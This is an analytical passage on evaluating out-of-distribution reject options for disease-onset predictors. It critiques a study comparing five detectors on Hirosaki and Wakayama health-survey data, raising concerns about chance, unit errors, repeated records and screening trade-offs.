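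**Performance on the rejected set.** In the ten-case example, the detector rejects B, F, I and D at a rejection rate of 40%. The predictor orders two of the three pairs in that set correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.889 on the retained set. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies three of the four rejected people correctly (75%), compared with 67% of the retained ones. The predictor does worse on the rejected set by AUROC but better by accuracy, so a report should use the same measure for this check as for the curve. In a real study, the check is often imprecise because the rejected set contains few positives. If AUROC on the rejected set is high but the average predicted risk is far from the observed rate, the clinic should try correcting the scores before it starts turning people away.

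**Matched random rejection.** At the same rejection rate, the detector has removed one positive and three negatives. There are 80 ways to remove one of the four positives and three of the six negatives. The mean average precision across all 80 is 0.834, compared with 0.747 for the baseline and 0.917 for the detector. About half of the detector's gain therefore comes from how many people it removed from each class rather than which people it chose. The mean AUROC across the 80 sets equals the baseline of 0.792, as expected, but 31 sets match or exceed the detector's 0.889. Shuffling the OOD scores separately within each class extends this check to the whole curve.

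A clinic already has the predicted risks, so an OOD detector has to justify the extra work by improving on the predictor's own confidence. In the example, rejecting the three people with risks closest to 0.5 (F, E and G) gives an accuracy of 0.857, much better than the detector's 0.714 at the same rejection rate, but an AUROC of 0.833, worse than the detector's 0.917. Because the confidence rule can lower AUROC when positives are rare, beating it on an AUROC curve may be easy. A method designed for AUROC, such as AUCROSS, is a fairer comparison. The analyst should also test a combination of confidence and OOD score, with the weight chosen on separate data. If the combination does no better than confidence alone, the OOD score adds nothing useful for this purpose.

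**Data without shift.** Suppose that AUROC at a new hospital rises from 0.78 to 0.81 when the detector rejects 20% of patients. If AUROC on held-out patients from the original hospital rises from 0.85 to 0.88 at the same rejection rate, the detector finds patients who are hard to predict at both places, and the 0.07 gap between the hospitals remains. If AUROC instead stays at 0.85 at the original hospital and rises to 0.84 at the new one, rejection has removed most of the gap, which is much better evidence that the detector deals with the shift. The held-out patients must be new to both the detector and the prediction model, since either may treat its own training cases differently.

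**Who is in each set.** If the rejected patients average 78 years old and the retained ones 55, the detector may be picking up little more than old age, and the analyst should compare it with a simple age limit. An age limit that worked as well would be easier to run and to explain to patients. Comparing the sets also shows which patients lose access to the model. An improvement on the retained set is less attractive if nearly all of them belong to the group with the highest risk. A difference in prevalence between the sets is a reason to look closely at matched random rejection, especially for PR-AUC.

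These checks narrow down the explanations but don't always leave only one. For example, older patients can be rare in the training data, harder to make predictions for and at higher risk of disease. The analyst can then compare rejected and retained patients of similar age. If the predictor still does worse on the rejected patients, age alone doesn't explain the result.

### Showing all four outcomes

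An accuracy curve combines changes that have very different consequences for patients. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (Hasler and Fischer, 2024) therefore plots, in stacked layers, the number of cases with each combination of true and predicted class as rejection increases. In disease detection, the four layers are sick people correctly flagged, sick people missed, healthy people correctly cleared and healthy people wrongly flagged.

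One example of a stacked plot uses 240 simulated cases, 80 representing ill people and 160 representing healthy people. As the cases with the least certain predictions were rejected, accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the cases were gone, then rose steeply. The stacked plot, unlike the accuracy curve, shows why. The classifier missed few ill people at any stage, and most of its errors were healthy people whom it called ill. Beyond 70% rejection, the number of these false alarms fell sharply while the number of correctly identified ill people stayed fairly stable.

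The authors' software can also place errors below a horizontal line and correct predictions above it. When it divides the counts by the size of the retained set, the heights above and below the line are the accuracy and the error rate. The undivided counts are better for seeing whom the detector rejects, as they are in the ten-case example:

| Rejection rate | Sick, flagged | Sick, missed | Healthy, cleared | Healthy, flagged |
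|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The fourth rejection removes a sick person whom the predictor had correctly flagged. The plot shows that the one missed case, G, is still in the retained set at a rejection rate of 40%. A clinic that mainly wanted to avoid missed disease would have turned away four of its ten patients without preventing that error. The plot needs a cut-off on predicted risk, so it can't explain every movement of an AUROC curve.

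## The disease-onset study that used AUROC-rejection curves and Kendall's tau

Published studies rarely report every number these checks need, but Tosaki and colleagues report enough to attempt several. They call their method the out-of-distribution reject option for prediction (ODROP). The numbers below come from their 2024 preprint.

### Data and predictors

The Hirosaki training data come from an annual health survey in the city's Iwaki district and contain 15,454 records from 2005 to 2020. The Wakayama test data contain 1,531 records from 2018 and 2019. Of the 383 items the two surveys share, the researchers kept the 334 that had less than half their values missing at both sites and covered at least two consecutive years. These items include blood tests, lung function, body composition, sleep and diet. The people in Wakayama were older, with a mean age of 65 compared with 56 in Hirosaki.

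Each disease has its own predictor, which estimates whether a person will meet the criteria for that disease within a year. For diabetes, the criteria are an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, a fasting blood sugar of at least 126 mg/dL, or treatment with diabetes drugs. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The researchers built the predictors with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They cut the 334 measurements to 20 per disease by repeatedly dropping the least useful.

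| Disease | Onset within a year, Hirosaki | Onset within a year, Wakayama |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 258 of 10,359 (2.5%) | 12 of 312 (3.8%) |
| Dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) | 1,508 of 4,601 (32.8%) | 22 of 93 (23.7%) |
| Hypertension | 1,139 of 6,649 (17.1%) | 33 of 179 (18.4%) |

The dyslipidemia test set is probably so small because many people already had the condition. An LDL cholesterol of 120 mg/dL is enough for a diagnosis under the study's criteria, and the Wakayama average was 121.7.

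### The five OOD scores

All five detectors use all 334 measurements. The autoencoder is trained without disease labels, so the same one is used for all three diseases. The other four detectors take their scores from neural networks that predict onset, so separate networks are trained for each disease.

- **Autoencoder reconstruction loss.** The autoencoder here, a variational one, compresses each record to 75 numbers before rebuilding it. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values.
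- **Ensemble standard deviation.** Five networks, trained from different random starting points, each predict the person's risk. The score is the standard deviation of the five predictions.
- **Ensemble epistemic uncertainty.** This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If two networks both predict 50%, the score is 0 because they agree. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.
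- **Energy.** A network has two raw outputs, one for onset and one for no onset. The score is minus the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so it is high when both outputs are low.
- **GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement).** This method fits a normal distribution to each class in the network's internal features and scores people by their distance from the class centres.

Besides the direction of GEM, two formulas in the preprint need correcting before implementation. The standard deviation formula omits the square on each deviation, and since deviations from a mean sum to zero, the score as printed is always zero. The average entropy formula omits a minus sign, so subtracting it would add the two kinds of uncertainty. Both are probably misprints, which readers can check against the researchers' public code.

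### Results

AUROC was lower in Wakayama than in Hirosaki by 0.11 for diabetes, 0.09 for dyslipidemia and 0.02 for hypertension. PR-AUC was lower by 0.116, 0.253 and 0.012, respectively. Dyslipidemia was nine percentage points less prevalent in Wakayama, which may explain part of its large drop in PR-AUC.

The autoencoder raised AUROC for diabetes in Wakayama from 0.80 to 0.90 at a rejection rate of 31.1%, or about 97 of the 312 people. No other detector raised it. For dyslipidemia, the autoencoder raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76 at 34%. For hypertension, the autoencoder's curve stayed near the baseline, while the two ensemble scores did about equally well. Epistemic uncertainty raised AUROC from about 0.81 to 0.875 at 30.7%.

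The next table lists the detectors that Tosaki and colleagues name as having a positive Kendall's tau.

| Disease | Hirosaki, AUROC | Wakayama, AUROC | Wakayama, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Autoencoder | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, energy, ensemble epistemic |
| Dyslipidemia | Energy, ensemble standard deviation | Autoencoder | Energy, ensemble epistemic |
| Hypertension | Autoencoder, energy, GEM, ensemble standard deviation | Ensemble epistemic, ensemble standard deviation | Autoencoder, energy, ensemble epistemic |

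The researchers judged the detectors by how steadily performance rose (measured by tau), how far it rose, and how many people each detector had to reject to reach the peak. They concluded that the autoencoder is the best choice for health and medical data. It had the only positive tau for AUROC on two of the three diseases in Wakayama, and for dyslipidemia it improved AUROC at a lower rejection rate than epistemic uncertainty did.

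That conclusion is broader than the results support. The autoencoder's two successes in Wakayama together rest on 34 cases of onset, and the ensembles did better on hypertension. Epistemic uncertainty also had a positive tau for PR-AUC on all three diseases, with the largest improvement, although PR-AUC fell below its peak at higher rejection rates. GEM's weak results are hard to interpret. It did worse than energy on both measures, which the researchers take as evidence that advances in image research do not always carry over to tabular data. But if their program used the GEM formula with the sign as printed, it first rejected the people most similar to the training data.

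The Hirosaki results also include cases where tau did not match the gain in mean AUROC over the baseline, because tau does not take the baseline into account. Energy had a positive tau for dyslipidemia and hypertension but was not among the detectors that raised mean AUROC above the baseline for either disease. The autoencoder produced the largest gain for dyslipidemia, and epistemic uncertainty produced the largest for hypertension, but neither is listed as having a positive tau for the disease where its gain was largest.

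### How much of the gain could be chance

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. The Wakayama test sets have 12, 22 and 33 such people. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* warns that small validation sets lead to wide intervals and potentially misleading claims. Its illustration uses simulated samples with about 43 outcome events each, more than any of the Wakayama sets.

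The last two columns of the next table were calculated from the published figures and are not results of the study. They use Hanley and McNeil's formula and the random-walk approximation for a useless detector, both of which are rough with so few cases.

| Disease and detector | AUROC, baseline to peak | Standard error of the baseline | Chance that a useless detector peaks as high |
|---|---|---|---|
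| Diabetes, autoencoder | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Dyslipidemia, autoencoder | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Hypertension, ensemble epistemic | 0.81 to 0.875 | 0.05 | 8% |

None of the three gains is convincing alone. They can't simply be combined either, because the same people probably appear in more than one test set.

Even the drop in performance from Hirosaki to Wakayama is uncertain, because it is less than two standard errors for each disease. The measurements clearly differ between the two sites, but 12 cases of diabetes are too few to show that the predictor works less well in Wakayama.

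Choosing each peak on the Wakayama data biases the gains upwards, but the choice of detector is less of a problem than it looks. In Hirosaki, the largest gain in mean AUROC came from the autoencoder for diabetes and dyslipidemia and from epistemic uncertainty for hypertension, the same detectors that Tosaki and colleagues single out for each disease in Wakayama. An analyst who had chosen them on Hirosaki data alone would therefore have reached similar results. For dyslipidemia, the rejection rate at the peak was also nearly the same, at 33.2% in Hirosaki and 34% in Wakayama, a difference of about one person in 93. This agreement is the best evidence in the study that the detectors pick up a real signal, but it doesn't show that they detect dataset shift, because it rests partly on data with no shift between sites.

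### Is dataset shift the reason?

Within Hirosaki, the best detector raised AUROC by 0.015 for diabetes, 0.017 for dyslipidemia and 0.021 for hypertension. The last two gains are about three standard errors if each record is treated as a separate person, so they are less likely to be due to chance than the gains in Wakayama. Rejection therefore probably removes some people whose outcomes are hard to predict anywhere. If the Hirosaki estimates are accurate, this would account for about a seventh of the diabetes gain in Wakayama and a little under a third of the other two.

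The hypertension result is harder to attribute to shift. AUROC was only 0.02 lower in Wakayama than the Hirosaki baseline of 0.83, yet rejection raised it by about 0.07, well above that baseline. If the detector only undid the effect of the shift, AUROC should return to roughly the Hirosaki level. The researchers treat results that match or exceed the baseline as evidence that their method deals with dataset shift, but the gain beyond the baseline suggests that rejection left easier cases or that the gain was due to chance.

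Some of the shift between the sites also seems to come from how the data were recorded. Blood calcium, one of the diabetes predictor's 20 inputs, averages 9.5 in Hirosaki and 4.7 in Wakayama. The sites probably used different units, since 9.5 milligrams per decilitre is about 4.7 milliequivalents per litre. Twelve measurements of the body's electrical impedance at 500 kHz are zero for everyone in Wakayama, presumably because the device there did not use that frequency. Three of these measurements are inputs to the dyslipidemia predictor.

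If the models received these values unchanged, every person in Wakayama had a calcium level about 12 standard deviations below the Hirosaki mean. A decision tree that splits on calcium would send nearly all of them down the same branch, so the predictor could no longer use calcium to tell them apart. Rejecting a third of them would not help, because the other two thirds have the same problem. Multiplying calcium by two and treating the zeros as missing might help everyone.

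The same values could also distort the OOD scores. If the researchers standardised the measurements and the autoencoder reconstructs typical Hirosaki values, these 13 items could contribute more to the reconstruction loss than the other 321 combined. The order of rejection would then depend partly on how far each person's expected impedance is from zero, which varies with body build. This is speculation, but anyone with access to the data could test it quickly.

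The Hirosaki baseline may also be too high. *Two Distinct Groups Are Shown to Be at Risk of Diabetes*, which uses the same annual survey, reports that 979 of the 1,167 people examined in 2014 came back at least once by 2019. Many of the 15,454 records therefore belong to the same people. Tosaki and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation without saying whether they kept each person's records in one fold. If they did not, the models were tested partly on people whose other records were in the training data, which would inflate the baseline and make the drop from Hirosaki to Wakayama look larger than it is.

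### Future patients among the rejected

The researchers used SHAP values to divide each prediction into contributions from the individual measurements. They grouped the 12 people in Wakayama who developed diabetes by these values and compared those the autoencoder rejected at 31.1% with those it retained. HbA1c contributed most to the predictions, and it was lower in the rejected people. The researchers interpret this as a shift in HbA1c that strongly affects the predictor, unlike shifts in other measurements that hardly matter.

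A less favourable interpretation is that the rejected future patients may be the ones whom the predictor would have ranked too low, since a person with a low HbA1c usually gets a low predicted risk. Removing them would raise AUROC. With 12 positives and an AUROC of 0.80, very few such removals would produce the reported gain. If the detector rejected four future patients who, on average, ranked above 60% of the people who stayed healthy, the other eight would average 90%, and AUROC would be 0.90 even if nobody else were rejected. Rejecting two future patients with an average of 30% would have the same effect.

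These people's HbA1c values were not necessarily unfamiliar, either. The mean HbA1c was 5.7% in Hirosaki and 5.8% in Wakayama, so a future patient with a lower value than other future patients may be closer to the average person. The hypertension results, which used a different detector, show a similar pattern. Among people who developed hypertension, the researchers link the rejected group to lower contributions from systolic blood pressure, the obvious warning sign for that disease.

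Diabetes with a fairly low HbA1c is common enough to matter. Shimodaira, Okaniwa and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Hemoglobin A1c Levels for Screening of Diabetes and Prediabetes*, gave glucose tolerance tests to 1,372 Japanese adults without known diabetes. A cut-off of 6.0% detected 83.7% of those with diabetes, so about one in six had a lower value. *Analysis of the relationship between the HbA1c screening results and the development and worsening of diabetes*, which followed 140,000 people in Japan, warns that a normal HbA1c can be misleading and that doctors should consider earlier years' results.

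A screening programme exists partly to find such people. The following numbers are invented, apart from the totals of 12 and 300 and the 97 rejections, but they show how a better AUROC can accompany a worse programme. Suppose that without a detector the predictor flags 8 of the 12 future patients and 60 of the other 300 people. With the detector, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | No prediction |
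|---|---|---|---|
| Develop diabetes | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Stay healthy | 41 | 166 | 93 |

The share of future patients flagged rises from 67% to 88% among people who get a prediction, but falls to 58% among all 12 future patients.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long dealt with inconclusive results, and they use tables like this one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* recommends showing inconclusive results separately for people with and without the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that leaving out people with inconclusive results can restrict a study to an unrepresentative group. It recommends a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the person is ill and as a false alarm if the person is healthy. Under this rule, the programme in the example would have flagged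 58% of future patients and cleared 55% of healthy people, compared with 67% and 80% without the detector.

This rule is too harsh if rejected people get a proper examination instead of a prediction. If the programme gave a glucose test to all 97 rejected people as well as the 48 flagged ones, it might find 11 of the 12 future patients, but it would use 145 tests. If it instead tested the 145 people with the highest predicted risks, it would find about 10 of the 12, assuming the predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores. The detector is useful in screening only if using it finds more future patients than testing by predicted risk alone would, for the same number of tests.

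### Energy and PR-AUC

In Wakayama, the energy score steadily raised PR-AUC but never raised AUROC, which the researchers call notable. A change in prevalence could produce this pattern. If a detector rejected 125 of the 312 people in the diabetes test set and only one of them was a future patient, the prevalence among the rest would rise from 3.8% to 5.9%, which would tend to raise PR-AUC.

A real improvement could also raise PR-AUC noticeably without raising AUROC, if rejection removed a few false alarms near the top of the ranking while other rejections cancelled the effect on AUROC. It is also unclear whether the improvement was real for epistemic uncertainty, whose tau on diabetes and dyslipidemia was positive for PR-AUC but not for AUROC.

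### The practical case for the method

The method is easy to adopt. The detector is a separate filter, so a clinic can add it to a model already in use. The researchers also point out that building the detector requires no data from the new site. Methods that adapt a model to a new population usually need data from both the original and the new patients, which privacy rules make difficult to get, or a large local sample for retraining, which small clinics rarely have.

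Some information from the new site is still needed. The researchers used missing-data rates at both sites to choose the 334 measurements, and a new clinic would have to collect the same ones.

Tosaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make a prediction for everyone, and that the rejected people need a model suited to their own site. They therefore suggest choosing between rejection and adaptation, or combining them, depending on the setting. A clinic could use rejection while it collects enough data to adapt the predictor.

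Like the sepsis system, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) is a counterexample to Tosaki and colleagues' claim to be the first to apply OOD detection to actual health data. It proposed tests for choosing a detector and tried them on electronic health records. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) is a benchmark of OOD detection in medical tables, a kind of resource Tosaki and colleagues say is missing.

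### Figures that would settle the doubts

Most of the open questions can be answered by reanalyzing data the researchers already have. The main exception is whether the results are due to chance, which can only be tested with data from more people who fall ill.

| Doubt | Figures that would help |
|---|---|
| The gains may be due to chance. | Bootstrap intervals for the gain in Wakayama at the rejection rates chosen in Hirosaki, and the same gain in a new population with at least 100 cases of onset |
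| The detectors may find people who are hard to predict anywhere. | Gains at both sites for the same detector at the same rejection rate |
| Recording differences may cause part of the shift. | Baselines and curves after converting calcium to one unit and treating the impedance zeros as missing |
| Repeated records may inflate the Hirosaki baseline. | Cross-validation with each person's records in a single fold |
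| The autoencoder may withhold future patients whom the predictor ranks low. | The number of future patients rejected at each rate, their predicted risks, and AUROC when only those patients are removed |
| Screening may find fewer people. | The share of all future patients found, compared with testing the same number of people by predicted risk alone |
| Energy may raise PR-AUC by changing the prevalence. | Retained prevalence, and PR-AUC recalculated at the original prevalence |
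| The autoencoder may mainly reject older people. | The ages of rejected and retained people, and the curve for a simple age limit |
| GEM may have run in the wrong direction. | Average GEM scores for held-out Hirosaki records and for Wakayama records |
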